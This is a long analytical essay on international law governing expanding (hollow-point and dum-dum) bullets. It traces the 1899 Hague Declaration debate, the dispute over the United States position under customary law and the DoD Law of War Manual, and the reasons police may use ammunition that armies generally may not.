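# Where the ban on expanding bullets stops: police use, the United States and military reinterpretation

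## What the 1899 Declaration forbids and whom it binds

An expanding bullet is built to widen or flatten when it strikes flesh. The two main kinds are the hollow-point, which has a cavity in its nose that opens it on impact, and the soft-point, whose metal jacket stops short of the tip and leaves the lead core exposed there. Police forces and civilians in many countries use them routinely. Armies mostly fire full metal jacket ammunition, also called ball, in which a hard metal shell encloses the core so that the bullet usually keeps its shape in the body.

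That split stems from a very short treaty, the Hague Declaration of 29 July 1899, whose parties promised one another not to use expanding bullets in war. The United States never joined, and its military lawyers hold that an expanding bullet is unlawful only if it is calculated to cause superfluous injury, meaning harm to combatants beyond what military necessity justifies. Most other governments read the law more strictly.

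### How an expanding bullet wounds

A moving bullet carries kinetic energy equal to half its mass times the square of its velocity:

E = ½mv²

The result is in joules when mass is in kilograms and velocity is in metres per second. Doubling the mass doubles the energy, and doubling the speed quadruples it. But total energy is a poor guide to the wound, because a bullet that passes through a body keeps much of its energy. According to *Permitted for law enforcement purposes but prohibited in the conduct of hostilities* (2017), a legal article with a long passage on ballistics, the energy that matters is what the bullet loses on the way through. For a bullet of constant mass that enters at speed v₁ and leaves at speed v₂, this is ½m(v₁² − v₂²).

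The early jacketed bullet of the British .303 rifle kept its pointed shape and lost only about 20% of its energy in the body, so it came out at almost nine tenths of its entry speed. The dum-dum, a modified version of the same bullet, mushroomed on impact and lost about 80%. It carried 3,136 joules at the muzzle, so at close range it would have left about 2,500 joules in the body, compared with about 630 for a bullet of equal energy that did not expand.

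The energy does its damage by throwing tissue aside. A large temporary cavity opens around the bullet's path and closes within milliseconds, leaving a smaller permanent one, but by then the compression has destroyed tissue well away from the path. The liver is especially vulnerable. Destruction is greatest when the bullet stops inside the body, because it then transfers all its energy to the tissue. Finabel (2026), a cooperation body of European armies, notes that expanding bullets often lodge in the target because they lose their energy there. This braking makes the wound worse, but it also reduces over-penetration, the danger that a bullet goes through its target and hits someone behind.

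### The dum-dum at The Hague

Britain adopted the small-bore .303 Lee-Metford rifle in the late nineteenth century. Older rifles had fired plain lead bullets. According to a statement that the British delegation prepared for the Hague conference, the new rifle's bullets had a hard jacket because bare lead would have clogged the tight rifling, not for any humanitarian purpose. Holls, a member of the American delegation, reprinted the statement in his history, *The Peace Conference at the Hague*.

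The jacketed bullet also had about half the cross-section of its predecessor, and British officers complained that it did not stop people. In the Chitral campaign of 1895, on India's north-western frontier, it drilled through bone without fracturing it. Sir John Ardagh, Britain's military delegate, told the conference of a man in one of the Indian wars who was hit by five of these bullets and still walked a considerable distance to an English hospital. According to 1914-1918-online's *Dum Dums*, the Indian army developed an expanding bullet in 1896 at its arsenal in Dum Dum, outside Calcutta. The government in London chose its own variant, the Mark IV, which had a small cylindrical cavity in the head.

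These reports came from officers who wanted a different bullet, and not every colonial army agreed. The Dutch delegate Jonkheer van Karnebeek told the British privately that Dutch troops were quite satisfied with fully jacketed bullets, which reached enemies behind jungle and stockades.

The Russian programme for the conference did not mention bullets. Hull's *The Two Hague Conferences*, which follows the official record closely, credits the Swiss delegate, Colonel Künzli, with raising the subject. General den Beer Poortugael of the Netherlands then said that his government had instructed him to demand a formal ban on dum-dums. The conference adopted a text proposed by the Russian delegate, Colonel Gilinsky, with an amendment by General Mounier of France.

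Ardagh first answered the Dutch demand by saying that the dum-dum was an ordinary projectile. At a later meeting, when he voted against the text, he argued that colonial war was different. He said a European soldier hit by a small bullet goes off to the ambulance, whereas a "savage" keeps coming and cuts off your head. Arthur Raffalovich of Russia replied that both were men and deserved the same treatment, and Auguste Beernaert, the Belgian chairman, thought the meeting agreed with Raffalovich. Ardagh later argued instead that critics had the wrong bullet in mind. Professor Bruns's experiments at Tübingen, which had given the dum-dum its reputation, used a bullet whose lead tip stuck out of the jacket by about one diameter. Ardagh conceded that the wounds were frightful but said the dum-dum exposed only a very small piece of lead.

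On 21 July 1899 the full conference adopted the text by twenty-two votes to two. Britain and the United States voted against it, and Portugal abstained.

The Declaration obliges its parties to abstain from using bullets "which expand or flatten easily in the human body", in the English translation that the British government printed in the *Accession of the United Kingdom to the Declarations Signed at The Hague* (1907). Its two examples are a bullet whose hard jacket leaves part of the core bare and one whose jacket has cuts in it. Because the words "such as" introduce these examples, the ban also covers a bullet with a different kind of jacket if it expands easily.

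### Crozier's objection

Captain William Crozier, an army ordnance officer, made the American case against this wording. He objected to defining the ban by a bullet's construction. He said he was not defending the dum-dum, about which he knew only what he had heard at the conference, and that the United States was satisfied with its own bullet and did not intend to use one of the forbidden class.

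Crozier objected that nobody had shown this type of bullet to be cruel. The only evidence before the delegates was the Tübingen experiment, which concerned another bullet. He also thought the ban would catch harmless designs. If rifle calibres kept shrinking, armies would look for ways to restore the lost shock, and he told the plenary session that "it is quite possible that a bullet may be invented that expands uniformly" and so causes no needlessly cruel wounds. He saw no reason to forbid such a bullet in advance. A ban on expansion might also push designers towards crueller bullets. He described one made to turn over and travel end over end through the body, which the text would allow, and said that a technical officer could go on suggesting such designs indefinitely.

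His alternative was to forbid bullets "inflicting wounds of useless cruelty" and, in general, any bullet that did more than was necessary to put a man out of action. The conference never voted on it, because the delegations decided by seventeen to eight to vote on the original text first, and then adopted that text. Holls, who was not a neutral judge, was indignant and predicted that history would vindicate the Americans and the British.

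Part of Crozier's argument still holds. Some non-expanding bullets tumble in the body and cause wounds like those of the dum-dum, as *Permitted for law enforcement purposes but prohibited in the conduct of hostilities* acknowledges, and some expanding bullets carry too little energy to do comparable harm. Judging by the record of the debate, his complaint about evidence was also fair.

Crozier's amendment was too vague to be effective, as opponents pointed out at the time. Each army would decide for itself how much force was "necessary" to stop a man. The British government already maintained that it had deliberately chosen the least destructive bullet that would do this, and Ardagh listed Crozier's wording among the texts that Britain could accept. Crozier insisted that his amendment did not license the dum-dum and would rule it out if someone made out a case against it. But no one at the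 conference had a procedure for hearing such a case, and Britain would have kept using the bullet in the meantime.

### Construction and effects

Crozier and the majority disagreed over which of two kinds of legal test to use, and later disputes about expanding bullets keep returning to the same choice. A construction test is based on whether the bullet expands or flattens easily in the body. An inspector can determine that by cutting the bullet open and firing a few test shots, without knowing how badly the wounded suffer or what the army gains. An effects test compares the injury with the military need for it, and honest people can disagree about that even when they have the same wound data.

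Both have roots in the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868. Its preamble, in the text of the *Declaration Renouncing the Use, in Time of War, of Explosive Projectiles* from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), states that the only legitimate object of war is to weaken the enemy's military forces, that disabling men is enough for that, and that arms go too far if they "uselessly aggravate the sufferings of disabled men" or make their death inevitable. The rule that follows is purely technical and bans any projectile under 400 grammes that is explosive or carries fulminating or inflammable substances. Ardagh and Crozier both appealed to the preamble's principle about effects, while the majority copied the Declaration's structure, putting a humane purpose in the preamble and a technical rule after it.

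Crozier did get an effects test from the conference, but in a different treaty, the convention on land warfare. The Small Arms Defense Journal notes that the draft of that treaty already contained the language of superfluous injury, and the delegates went on to adopt it. The United States ratified the convention in March 1902, according to the treaty record in *Laws and Customs of War on Land*. The English wording of the 1907 version prohibits arms and projectiles "calculated to cause unnecessary suffering". According to the ICRC's *140th Anniversary of the 1868 St. Petersburg Declaration*, the general rule now binds every party to every armed conflict, including rebel groups, whether or not they have signed a treaty.

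Both tests can therefore apply to the same bullet and give different results. A jacketed bullet that tumbles violently passes the first test but may fail the second, while a slow hollow-point may do the reverse. In *The 1899 Hague Declaration concerning expanding bullets*, Coupland and Loye (2003) called the Declaration effective because they knew of no proven violation in more than a century. But they concluded that its strict wording does not always serve its apparent purpose of preventing the needless suffering caused by very large bullet wounds.

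At the first review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with separate protocols for particular arms, Switzerland proposed a numerical effects test. It would have banned any bullet that, fired from 25 metres or more, transferred more than 20 joules per centimetre to human tissue in the first 15 centimetres of its path. A laboratory could have checked this, and the shape of the jacket would no longer have mattered. The proposal was never adopted, so the law still has a construction test in one treaty and a loosely worded effects test alongside it.

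### Whom the Declaration binds

The Declaration binds its parties only in a war between two or more of them, and it stops binding them as soon as a non-party joins the war on either side. The drafters took this participation clause, nearly unchanged, from the St Petersburg Declaration.

India and Pakistan are both parties, so in a war between the two, neither could lawfully use expanding bullets under the treaty. If the United States, which is not a party, joined either side, the treaty would cease to bind India and Pakistan, even toward each other. The treaty also does not cover civil wars or wars against an opponent that has not joined it. At a meeting in the Hotel des Indes on 8 July 1899, Van Karnebeek tried to win over the British by telling them that the clause would leave them free to use bullets "of a most effective stopping character" in colonial campaigns. Although speakers at the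 conference had argued that savage and civilised enemies were equally men, the text protected only the soldiers of governments that had joined.

General Davis of the United States proposed Crozier's formula again at the second Hague conference in 1907, but Beernaert, who was presiding again, ruled it outside the programme. Beernaert added that the 1899 conference had unanimously rejected the formula and that Crozier had then signed the Declaration. Hull notes that neither statement was correct. Portugal acceded to the Declaration on 29 August 1907, and Britain, which had opposed it in 1899, acceded the next day. The United States was then the only government from the 1899 conference that had not joined.

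The Netherlands keeps the official list of parties in the Dutch Treaty Database. The entry for the *Declaration concerning the prohibition of the use of bullets* lists 38 parties, but three of them (Austria-Hungary, the union of Sweden and Norway, and the old Yugoslavia) no longer exist. That leaves 35 states, fewer than one in five members of the United Nations. Ukraine is the most recent addition, in 2015. The list records no withdrawals, although any party may leave on a year's notice. The United States, Canada, Australia and Brazil are not on the list.

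With so few parties and such a clause, the treaty alone would not cover most modern wars. A broader ban needs another legal basis. One view is that the ban has become customary international law, which binds states without a treaty because they generally follow its rules and regard them as law. On this view, the ban binds every state in war. US military lawyers hold that no such separate ban exists, so a state outside the treaty need only respect the general rule against superfluous injury. A third view is that the ban applies on the battlefield but not to police work. This view is compatible with either of the others, and *Permitted for law enforcement purposes but prohibited in the conduct of hostilities* combines it with a customary ban in war.

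## Whether the ban binds the United States

The United States never joined the 1899 Declaration, so the ban on expanding bullets can bind it only as customary international law. A widespread practice becomes customary law only if states follow it because they believe the law requires it, not merely for convenience. Lawyers call this belief opinio juris. Official documents such as military manuals are evidence of custom and also help to shape it, as Human Rights First's *Weak Spots for Human Rights Protections* points out.

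Few people dispute that armies have fired jacketed bullets almost exclusively for more than a century. They disagree about why armies did so and how much weight to give to what governments have written.

### The case for a universal ban

Supporters of a universal ban rely mainly on Rule 77 of the Red Cross's 2005 study of customary law. The rule repeats the Declaration's phrase about bullets that expand or flatten easily but drops the participation clause, so it covers every state and applies in both civil wars and wars between states. In *Expanding Bullets (Rule 77)*, Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck (2005) based the rule on numerous military manuals, national laws that make using such bullets in war an offence, and official statements. Many of the states concerned were not parties to the Declaration. Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck found that no state had asserted that using this ammunition would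 be lawful. They called United States practice ambiguous and considered it the only possible exception to a complete ban.

Chas (2026), in *Against the laws of humanity*, compares three of the manuals. The British manual, from 2004, treats the ban as customary law and stresses how needlessly serious the wounds are. Australia's, from 2006, lists expanding bullets among weapons calculated or modified to cause unnecessary suffering. Canada's, from 2001, forbids them as indiscriminate, which is an odd reason because expanding bullets are less likely to pass through the target and hit someone else. Neither Australia nor Canada has joined the Declaration, so their manuals can't base the ban on it. The two manuals are therefore useful evidence of custom, even if their drafters disagreed about the reason for the rule.

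In a 2007 response to the Red Cross study, the US government accepted that many of the rules were binding but complained that the study relied too much on manuals and too little on what armies do in operations. W. Hays Parks, a lawyer who worked on the law of war for the Army and the Defense Department, gave an example in the Small Arms Defense Journal. The German manual of 1992 forbade bullets that expand and bullets that deform or tumble early in the body. Yet three years earlier an American military surgeon had published photographs showing that Germany's version of the NATO 7.62 mm rifle bullet tended to turn quickly and break apart. When Parks pointed out the contradiction, the manual's author admitted that he had been unaware of it and had not consulted the army's ammunition specialists.

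A military manual can be a poor guide to what ammunition an army uses, but it is decent evidence of what the government believes the law to be. A customary rule depends on that belief as well as on what states do.

Governments have also written the ban into criminal law. The Rome Statute of 1998, the treaty that founded the International Criminal Court, makes it a war crime to use expanding bullets in a war between states. The Case Matrix Network, which publishes a guide to proving international crimes, notes that the Statute's wording is identical to the Declaration's and cites a legal commentary that describes the ban as customary. In June 2010 a review conference in Kampala agreed by consensus to extend the crime to internal conflicts. The United States is not a party to the Statute, so here too the text matters only as evidence of custom.

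Even sympathetic lawyers have doubts about Rule 77 as the Red Cross worded it. William Boothby, a British air force officer and weapons lawyer, accepts that a customary rule on expanding bullets exists, and he concedes that until fairly recently lawyers widely took this for granted. But "bullets which expand" could mean bullets designed to expand, bullets that normally will expand, or bullets that merely can. In *Differences in the Law of Weaponry When Applied to Non-International Armed Conflicts*, Boothby prefers a rule based on what the bullet is designed to do and linked to the principle against superfluous injury. He also notes that the British manual leaves expanding bullets off its list of weapons forbidden in internal conflicts, which is awkward for the Red Cross's claim that Rule 77 covers those conflicts too.

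### The Defense Department's answer

The Defense Department set out the opposing view in its Law of War Manual, first issued in June 2015. Section 6.5.4.4 states that the law of war does not forbid expanding bullets as such, and that they "are only prohibited if they are calculated to cause superfluous injury". The United States is not a party to the Declaration, so it has no duties under the Declaration itself.

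For its position on customary law, the department relied on a review it had conducted with the State Department in 2013. According to the passage Chas quotes, the review "reconfirmed" that the ban did not reflect customary international law. The drafters described this finding as consistent with the "longstanding position of the United States", which was to apply the general rule on unnecessary suffering but no separate ban on expanding bullets.

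They also had to explain why armies so rarely use these bullets if no law forbids them. They cited technical and military drawbacks, including safety and the risk of weapon malfunction. They also noted that police forces use such bullets routinely. From both points, they concluded that states do not regard expanding bullets as inherently inhumane.

Whether a bullet is lawful then depends on the word "calculated". Elsewhere in the Manual, the drafters define the superfluous injury rule as a ban on weapons designed to increase injury or suffering beyond what military necessity justifies. That definition would allow a hollow-point that an army chooses because it stops an attacker sooner or is less likely to over-penetrate, but would prohibit a bullet that made wounds worse for no military gain. In Just Security's *The DOD Law of War Manual Returns Hollow Point Bullets*, an Army lawyer who supports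 the policy called it "a critical oversight" that the section on expanding bullets never explains why they satisfy the rule. Readers have to infer the reason from the general definition.

The wording also favours the department. "Calculated to cause" comes from the 1907 Hague text, whereas Additional Protocol I of 1977, which the United States has not ratified, forbids weapons "of a nature to cause" superfluous injury. The Case Matrix Network prints both provisions. Because the older phrase focuses on what the designer intended and the newer one on what the weapon does, a bullet designed for a legitimate purpose is easier to defend under the older phrase. Under either one, a lawyer still has to compare the injury with the military advantage.

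The American conclusion has some support outside the United States. Boothby writes that Christopher Greenwood, a British international lawyer, reportedly doubted in 2001 whether the Declaration was customary law. Greenwood was thinking of urban fighting and operations against terrorists, where a bullet less likely to ricochet or pass through the target might spare civilians. He wondered whether some added injury to the target would necessarily be superfluous in those situations.

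The Manual's wording on bullets has not changed since these arguments began. The latest revision, in July 2023, was the third since 2015. It dealt mainly with how commanders decide whether a person or object is a lawful target, according to the Department of Defense's *Defense Department Updates Its Law of War Manual*. Chas quotes this edition in 2026, and the Department of Defense's *Other Official Documents Related to the Law of War* lists no replacement for it. In March 2026 Pete Hegseth, head of what is now called the War Department, ordered a "ruthless, no-excuses review" of its legal offices (Olay, 2026, *Hegseth calls for assessment, alignment of DOW legal functions, operations*). The section on expanding bullets has not changed since then.

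### Why armies kept to jacketed bullets

Parks argued in the Small Arms Defense Journal that the Declaration was an arms-control agreement in which each government gave up expanding bullets as long as opposing forces did the same. He pointed to its wording, in which the parties agreed to "abstain" from these bullets and the word "prohibit" does not appear. On this view, the delegates never decided that expanding bullets cause superfluous injury, and a state outside the agreement has no reason to think itself bound by it.

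This argument relies too heavily on the verb "abstain", which is a translation. In the French original, the parties forbid themselves ("s'interdisent") the use of such bullets. The participation clause does make the promise mutual, but a mutual promise can also be humanitarian. The St Petersburg Declaration has the same kind of clause, and its drafters still condemned explosive bullets as contrary to the laws of humanity. Parks also overlooked the Rome Statute when he wrote that no later treaty had repeated the Hague Declaration's text.

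Parks's account of why armies complied is more damaging to the customary rule. He argued that they kept to jacketed bullets for operational reasons: the bullets fed reliably, particularly in machine guns, armies had identified no need for anything else, and they wanted few types of ammunition in their supply lines. The history of ammunition partly supports him. Trobec (2026), in *Old Laws, New Bullets*, explains that smokeless powder put greater forces on a bullet than black powder had, so bullets needed a hard metal jacket.

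If Parks is right, a century of restraint proves much less than it seems to. An army that would have bought jacketed ammunition even without the Hague conference would behave the same way whether or not its government believed in a legal ban. Its behaviour would therefore be no evidence of that belief, the opinio juris needed alongside state practice. The fact that no state has claimed a right to expanding bullets would also mean less, because governments seldom assert a right to something they do not want.

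But reliability does not fully explain why armies avoided expanding bullets. The dum-dum had a hard jacket too, open only at the tip, and British troops fired it from their service rifles. Smokeless powder therefore ruled out bare lead bullets but not expanding ones. Britain also had a reason to want these bullets. According to Chas, its military delegates recommended joining the Declaration only if the ban became universal, because they feared an enemy whose bullets had "high stopping efficiency" while their own troops had no such bullets. Nor does reliability explain why governments criminalized expanding bullets, since they would not have needed to threaten prosecution if soldiers avoided the bullets only because they jammed.

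Parks therefore weakens the battlefield evidence but not most of the written evidence. The case for Rule 77 then depends heavily on manuals and statutes, the evidence the US government trusts least.

### What the war crime requires

The text of the Rome Statute seems to undercut the American position, since it copies the Declaration and does not mention superfluous injury. The Elements of Crimes, a companion document that sets out what a prosecutor must prove, complicates that reading. For a war between states, the prosecutor must show that using the bullets violates the law of armed conflict "because they expand or flatten easily in the human body", and that the perpetrator knew the bullets were such that using them "would uselessly aggravate suffering or the wounding effect".

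The Defense Department treats this awareness requirement as a limit on what the Statute forbids. According to the Manual, the crime covers only expanding bullets that are also calculated to cause superfluous injury, and the Statute does not ban expanding bullets as such. In Boothby's example, a soldier fires an expanding bullet at a suicide bomber or a hostage-taker because only instant incapacitation will save the people nearby. The extra injury serves a military purpose, so it is not superfluous and the soldier has committed no crime.

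On the stricter reading, the awareness requirement concerns only individual guilt. The Elements first describe the use of the bullets as unlawful because they expand, with no requirement that the wounds be excessive. The awareness requirement then distinguishes a soldier who understood what he was firing from one who was given the wrong ammunition. A government can break the law of war without any of its soldiers committing a war crime, so the ban on states may cover more than the crime does.

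The wording for international wars fits the stricter reading better, but the Kampala resolution of 2010 gives the United States a good argument. The delegates recorded in its preamble their understanding that the crime is committed only if the perpetrator uses the bullets "to uselessly aggravate suffering or the wounding effect", and they added "as reflected in customary international law". If they meant the added words to describe customary law, then states acting by consensus tied the customary rule to needless injury.

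The same paragraph also calls the crime a serious violation of the law governing internal conflicts. Boothby acknowledges that some lawyers may conclude from this that every use in such a conflict is unlawful and that the qualification limits only criminal liability. He was not certain how judges would handle the question. Under one article of the Statute, the Court "shall apply" the Elements, but under another they only "shall assist" it. The preamble's status is even less certain. The Rome Statute therefore supports Rule 77 less strongly than its text suggests, because governments that were willing to criminalise expanding bullets also accepted some link with useless suffering.

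### The "longstanding position"

The Manual's claim of a longstanding position fits the early record, since the American delegations of 1899 and 1907 both argued for Crozier's test. The later record is less consistent. In training material written while governments were still working on a ban on anti-personnel landmines, the Army acknowledged that the United States had never joined the Declaration, but taught that US practice accepted the ban as customary international law. It classed hollow-points as forbidden in armed conflict and allowed them in some situations outside international wars, such as hostage rescue and aircraft security.

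The Army lawyer writing for Just Security also recalled that judge advocates, the military's uniformed lawyers, had "long been taught" that hollow-points were unlawful in combat. Chas cites a 1977 article by Richard Baxter when describing the ban as part of general international law. According to a Chatham House history of US manuals, Baxter was the main author of the Army's 1956 manual.

The Just Security post says that the United States has consistently held Crozier's position since 1899, but it also calls the Manual's treatment of expanding bullets "a major shift in US policy". These claims are hard to reconcile, because both can be true only if the government held a view that it did not teach to its own lawyers. The post partly concedes this, saying that the department had taken no official position on using these bullets in combat outside counterterrorism operations until 2015, apart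 from several articles by Parks.

Training material does not settle a government's view of international law, and the Army's material may have been wrong about US policy. But the department can hardly dismiss it as irrelevant while asking other states to accept that its position has been consistent for more than a century. "Longstanding" is a fair description of the US refusal to join the treaty, but a much less convincing one of what the US military believed about customary law.

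In the 2015 Manual, the department changed its policy and, for the first time in an official manual for all the armed forces, its declared view of the law. Lawyers trained to tell commanders that hollow-points were forbidden now had to tell them otherwise. The Manual did not change the law itself, because either there was no customary ban to repeal or there was one that a single department could not repeal by denying it existed.

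The Manual gives the Defense Department's views, not necessarily those of the whole government, as the Lieber Institute's *Department of Defense Issues Update to DoD Law of War Manual* (2023) notes. The State Department's part in the 2013 review gives the position on bullets more authority than the Defense Department alone could have given it, but the position could change again. In 2023 the drafters declared that certain presumptions protecting possible civilians were customary law, although the United States had long denied this. *The July 2023 Revision of the DoD Law of War Manual*, also from the Lieber Institute, asks whether such a statement can itself create a customary rule for the United States, and urges the government to clarify this.

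A government's declared view also becomes part of the evidence of custom. Other governments can protest it, ignore it or follow it. Boothby thought if a significant number of states held expanding ammunition for use in international wars, the customary rule would become at least questionable and perhaps unsustainable.

### Whether the United States could exempt itself

Even if the ban is customary law, the United States could argue that it is exempt as a persistent objector. Under this doctrine, a customary rule does not bind a state that objected while the rule was forming and has kept objecting since. The UN's International Law Commission accepted the doctrine in its 2018 conclusions on customary law, which require the state to express its objection clearly, make it known to other states and maintain it persistently. An objection first made after the rule has formed does not exempt the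 state.

The early American objections help the case that the United States is a persistent objector, but they were objections to a treaty. A government can dislike a treaty's wording and later accept the same rule as custom, and the Army's training material taught that the United States had done so. In 2005, Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck found only ambiguity in US practice, while the persistent objector doctrine requires clear and consistent objection.

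Much depends on when the ban became customary law, but customary rules have no date of entry into force. If it became customary around the middle of the twentieth century, the clear statements of 2013 and 2015 came decades too late, unless the government can show that it objected in between. Parks's writings lend a little support, since he described the United States as accepting the Declaration only so far as it matched the rule against superfluous injury. But articles by a government lawyer carry much less weight than formal protests to other states.

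The United States has a better chance of showing that no separate ban on expanding bullets ever became customary law, or that the customary rule is the narrower one Boothby prefers, tied to design purpose and superfluous injury. In either case it would not need an exemption.

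## Why police may use bullets that armies may not

The 1899 Declaration does not cover policing, so a government can accept a strict ban on the battlefield and still give expanding bullets to its police. Britain treats the ban as customary law in its military manual, yet its police carry hollow-point bullets.

### How police forces changed over

Most big-city police departments in the United States had switched to hollow-point bullets long before New York did, the criminologist and former police officer James Fyfe said in NPR's *Alex Chadwick Talks With James Fyfe, A Criminologist At Temple University* (1997). New York's police commissioner, Howard Safir, announced the change on 3 March 1997. The city's transit and housing police already used hollow-points because jacketed bullets ricocheted off the steel and concrete of subway stations and housing projects and passed through people in crowds.

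Ayoob, in *The Dangers of Over-Penetrating Bullets*, quotes police figures published in the New York Times. In 1995 and 1996, New York officers firing jacketed bullets hit 15 bystanders. Eight of the bullets hit the bystander directly, five had first gone through another person and two had gone through an object. A bullet that always stopped in the first person it hit would have prevented five of the 15 injuries, but none of the eight direct hits. Police firing hollow-points still injured nine bystanders in the Empire State Building shooting, which Cournoyer, in *All 9 Injured Bystanders Shot by Police in Empire State Incident*, called a rare example of the bullets' drawbacks.

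Civil rights advocates objected to Safir's plan. Al Sharpton, then a candidate for mayor, called it "a sort of mobile death penalty strategy", according to the Associated Press' *Cops Aim To Boost Firepower*. The city's police complaints board appointed a committee, whose members went to a firing range in the Bronx, fired both kinds of bullet and watched police experts shoot into gelatin. The Civilian Complaint Review Board's *Report of the Committee on Hollow-Point Bullets* (1998) records that every hollow-point penetrated much less deeply than the jacketed bullets. The committee unanimously found the change reasonable. Its members admitted that they were not experts. The firing tests could not show how badly people would suffer. The committee also wrote that hollow-points were not "exploding dum-dums" because nearly all of them had only "flattened slightly", but the Declaration covers bullets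 that flatten easily, whether or not they explode.

Police also want a bullet that stops an attacker at once, since a wounded person can still shoot. Swiss police forces emphasised this when they asked for expanding ammunition in 2001, claiming that standard rounds had failed to stop suspects in 60% of cases. Swissinfo's *Controversy mounts over police plans to use dumdum bullets* reported the foreign ministry's objection that Switzerland would damage its image as an advocate of the law of war. By 2006 the canton of Vaud was adopting the bullets anyway. Beaumont's *Amnesty takes aim at new police bullets* reported that the Swiss Medical Association remained categorically opposed to ammunition that caused more permanent or life-threatening injuries. The French national police introduced expanding ammunition in 2010.

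London's Metropolitan Police gave both reasons when they made hollow-points standard for their marksmen. According to The Independent's *Police to use bullets that 'petal' for more impact*, the round resembled the ones that killed Jean Charles de Menezes, a Brazilian whom officers mistook for a terrorist in July 2005. In March 2025 the Police Service of Northern Ireland (PSNI) confirmed it was issuing hollow-points to frontline officers who carry the Glock 17 pistol. According to PSNI's *Hollow point ammunition* (2025), national police guidance called for this to bring the service into line with other British forces.

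Civilians use expanding bullets too. Hunters want a quick kill, and people who keep a gun for self-defence have much the same reasons as the police. By March 2013 San Francisco had banned sales of these bullets, and South San Francisco was considering an ordinance of its own. FFLGuard (2013) opposed the proposal in a letter, arguing that the constitution protects hollow-points because they are in common use for self-defence and hunting.

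### Two opposite criticisms

Campaigners against police hollow-points argue that a bullet too cruel to use on enemy soldiers must be too cruel to use on a government's own citizens. They can cite the International Court of Justice, which wrote in 1949 that elementary considerations of humanity are "even more exacting in peace than in war". The US Law of War Manual instead takes police use as a sign that the bullets are not inherently inhumane.

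American officials had made this same argument about tear gas in March 1965, when Secretary of State Dean Rusk and Defense Secretary Robert McNamara defended its use in Vietnam by pointing out that police all over the world used it. Governments later rejected that reasoning in the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993. The convention, to which the United States is a party, forbids tear gas as a method of warfare but allows it for law enforcement. So police use of a weapon does not show that states consider it lawful in war.

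The comparison with tear gas is limited because much of the case against using it in war rests on the danger of escalation. Soldiers under a gas attack will not wait to find out which gas it is and may respond with something deadlier. Nobody makes that argument about hollow-points. The Manual's narrower claim, that states do not think these bullets *inherently* cruel, is probably right, since a government that thought so would be unlikely to issue them to its police. A defender of the battlefield ban therefore needs another reason for treating soldiers and police differently. *Permitted for law enforcement purposes but prohibited in the conduct of hostilities* offers two, one based on the energy of the bullets and the other on the rules for when police may shoot.

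### The argument from energy

Police mostly fire pistols, whose bullets carry much less energy than the rifle bullets that alarmed the delegates in 1899. A bullet from the 9 × 19 mm cartridge, which many police forces use, leaves the barrel with 490 joules, compared with 3,136 for the dum-dum. Rounding these energies, Coupland and Loye put mortality from abdominal wounds, when surgical care is available, at about 12% for a 500-joule wound and over 50%, perhaps nearer 90%, for a 3,000-joule wound.

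Rifle bullets carry so much more energy than pistol bullets that a soldier hit by a permitted, non-expanding rifle bullet could absorb more energy than a suspect hit by a police hollow-point. The jacketed .303 left only a fifth of its energy in the body, but that fifth was about 627 joules, more than the 490 joules the pistol bullet carries in total.

Coupland's earlier study of the Red Cross's surgical records suggests that the risk of death rises sharply once a bullet deposits enough energy. Among patients with abdominal wounds who reached competent care after a few hours, fewer than 20% died when the wound had absorbed less than 1,100 joules, but 60% died at 1,400 joules and 80% at 1,500. No 9 mm pistol bullet carries close to that much energy, but modern assault rifle bullets carry more than 1,400 joules at the muzzle. If an expanding version transferred 80% of that, as the dum-dum did,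 it would deposit at least 1,120 joules, which is about where mortality starts to climb.

These figures leave out a lot. The 3,136 and 490 joules are muzzle energies, and a bullet loses energy in flight. The mortality rates cover one part of the body and a single energy transfer, whereas police often fire repeatedly. In one Harlem shooting, New York officers fired nearly 50 hollow-points at two fighting suspects, according to POLICE Magazine's *Wound Expert Says NYPD's Firepower In Harlem Was Sufficient* (2010). Death rates are also a poor measure of pain or the permanent injuries that worried the Swiss doctors. Most importantly, police choose between two bullets for the same pistol, not between a pistol hollow-point and a dum-dum, and the bullet that expands is meant to do more damage.

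The Declaration sets no minimum energy, so its wording covers a 9 mm hollow-point. *Permitted for law enforcement purposes but prohibited in the conduct of hostilities* concedes that such a bullet violates the letter of the Declaration but argues that it respects the spirit. Yet if low energy makes the bullet acceptable in a police officer's pistol, it should make the same bullet acceptable in a soldier's. The US Army later had to make this case for its own pistol round. The energy argument is a good reason to keep the ban on expanding rifle bullets, but it favours the American position on pistols.

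Police ammunition never fit the Hague rules well. *An Evaluation of Police Handgun Ammunition*, an older American report, records that when critics cited The Hague, supporters of hollow-points replied that the traditional police bullet did not comply either, because it was plain lead with no jacket.

### Switzerland's attempt to regulate energy

If energy is what matters, the law could regulate it directly. A draft that Switzerland proposed in the 1990s would have capped energy transfer at 20 joules per centimetre over the first 15 centimetres, or 300 joules in total if the limit is read as an average.

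The dum-dum would have failed the test badly. Some police bullets would also have failed if anyone had applied the test to them. A hollow-point that arrived with 490 joules and stopped within 15 centimetres would average about 33 joules per centimetre and fail. If it slowed evenly and took 30 centimetres to stop, it would average 16 and pass. Jacketed bullets that tumbled or broke up early would have failed too, so governments would have had to test their standard rifle ammunition and perhaps replace it.

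After governments failed to adopt the draft, Switzerland tried again for a ban on "dum-dum" bullets at the second review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Swissinfo noted that some Swiss cantonal police forces wanted to use the bullets at the time. No energy limit has become law. *Permitted for law enforcement purposes but prohibited in the conduct of hostilities* still describes a rule based on effects as the best future solution.

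### The argument from the rules on shooting

Some police fire expanding bullets from rifles, and the argument that pistol ammunition is weak cannot justify this use. On 26 March 2000 a Swiss police sniper used an expanding bullet in a military rifle to kill Ewald K., who had seriously wounded a policeman and barricaded himself, armed, in his apartment.

The better defence is that police may shoot to kill only in very few situations. The United Nations' Basic Principles on the Use of Force and Firearms, adopted in 1990, allow intentional lethal use of firearms only when it is "strictly unavoidable in order to protect life". In war, a soldier may attack enemy combatants at any time until they surrender or are out of action, even if they threaten nobody at that moment. The soldier also need not weigh the harm to them against the military gain.

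When a police officer lawfully shoots to kill, somebody's life is in immediate danger, and the extra injury from an expanding bullet may save it by stopping the attacker a second sooner. A soldier may lawfully shoot a sentry, a driver or a man running away. There is often no such urgency to stop him instantly, but an expanding bullet would wound him just as badly. If an army issued expanding bullets as standard, its soldiers would use them in all these cases.

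The argument holds only if police are as restrained as it assumes. De Menezes threatened nobody, and the officers who shot him were wrong about who he was. A bullet designed to incapacitate at once gives someone shot by mistake less chance of surviving. That is a reason to control police shooting more strictly, and perhaps to use a different bullet on ordinary patrol, but it does not make the same ammunition more suitable for war, where the freedom to kill is wider.

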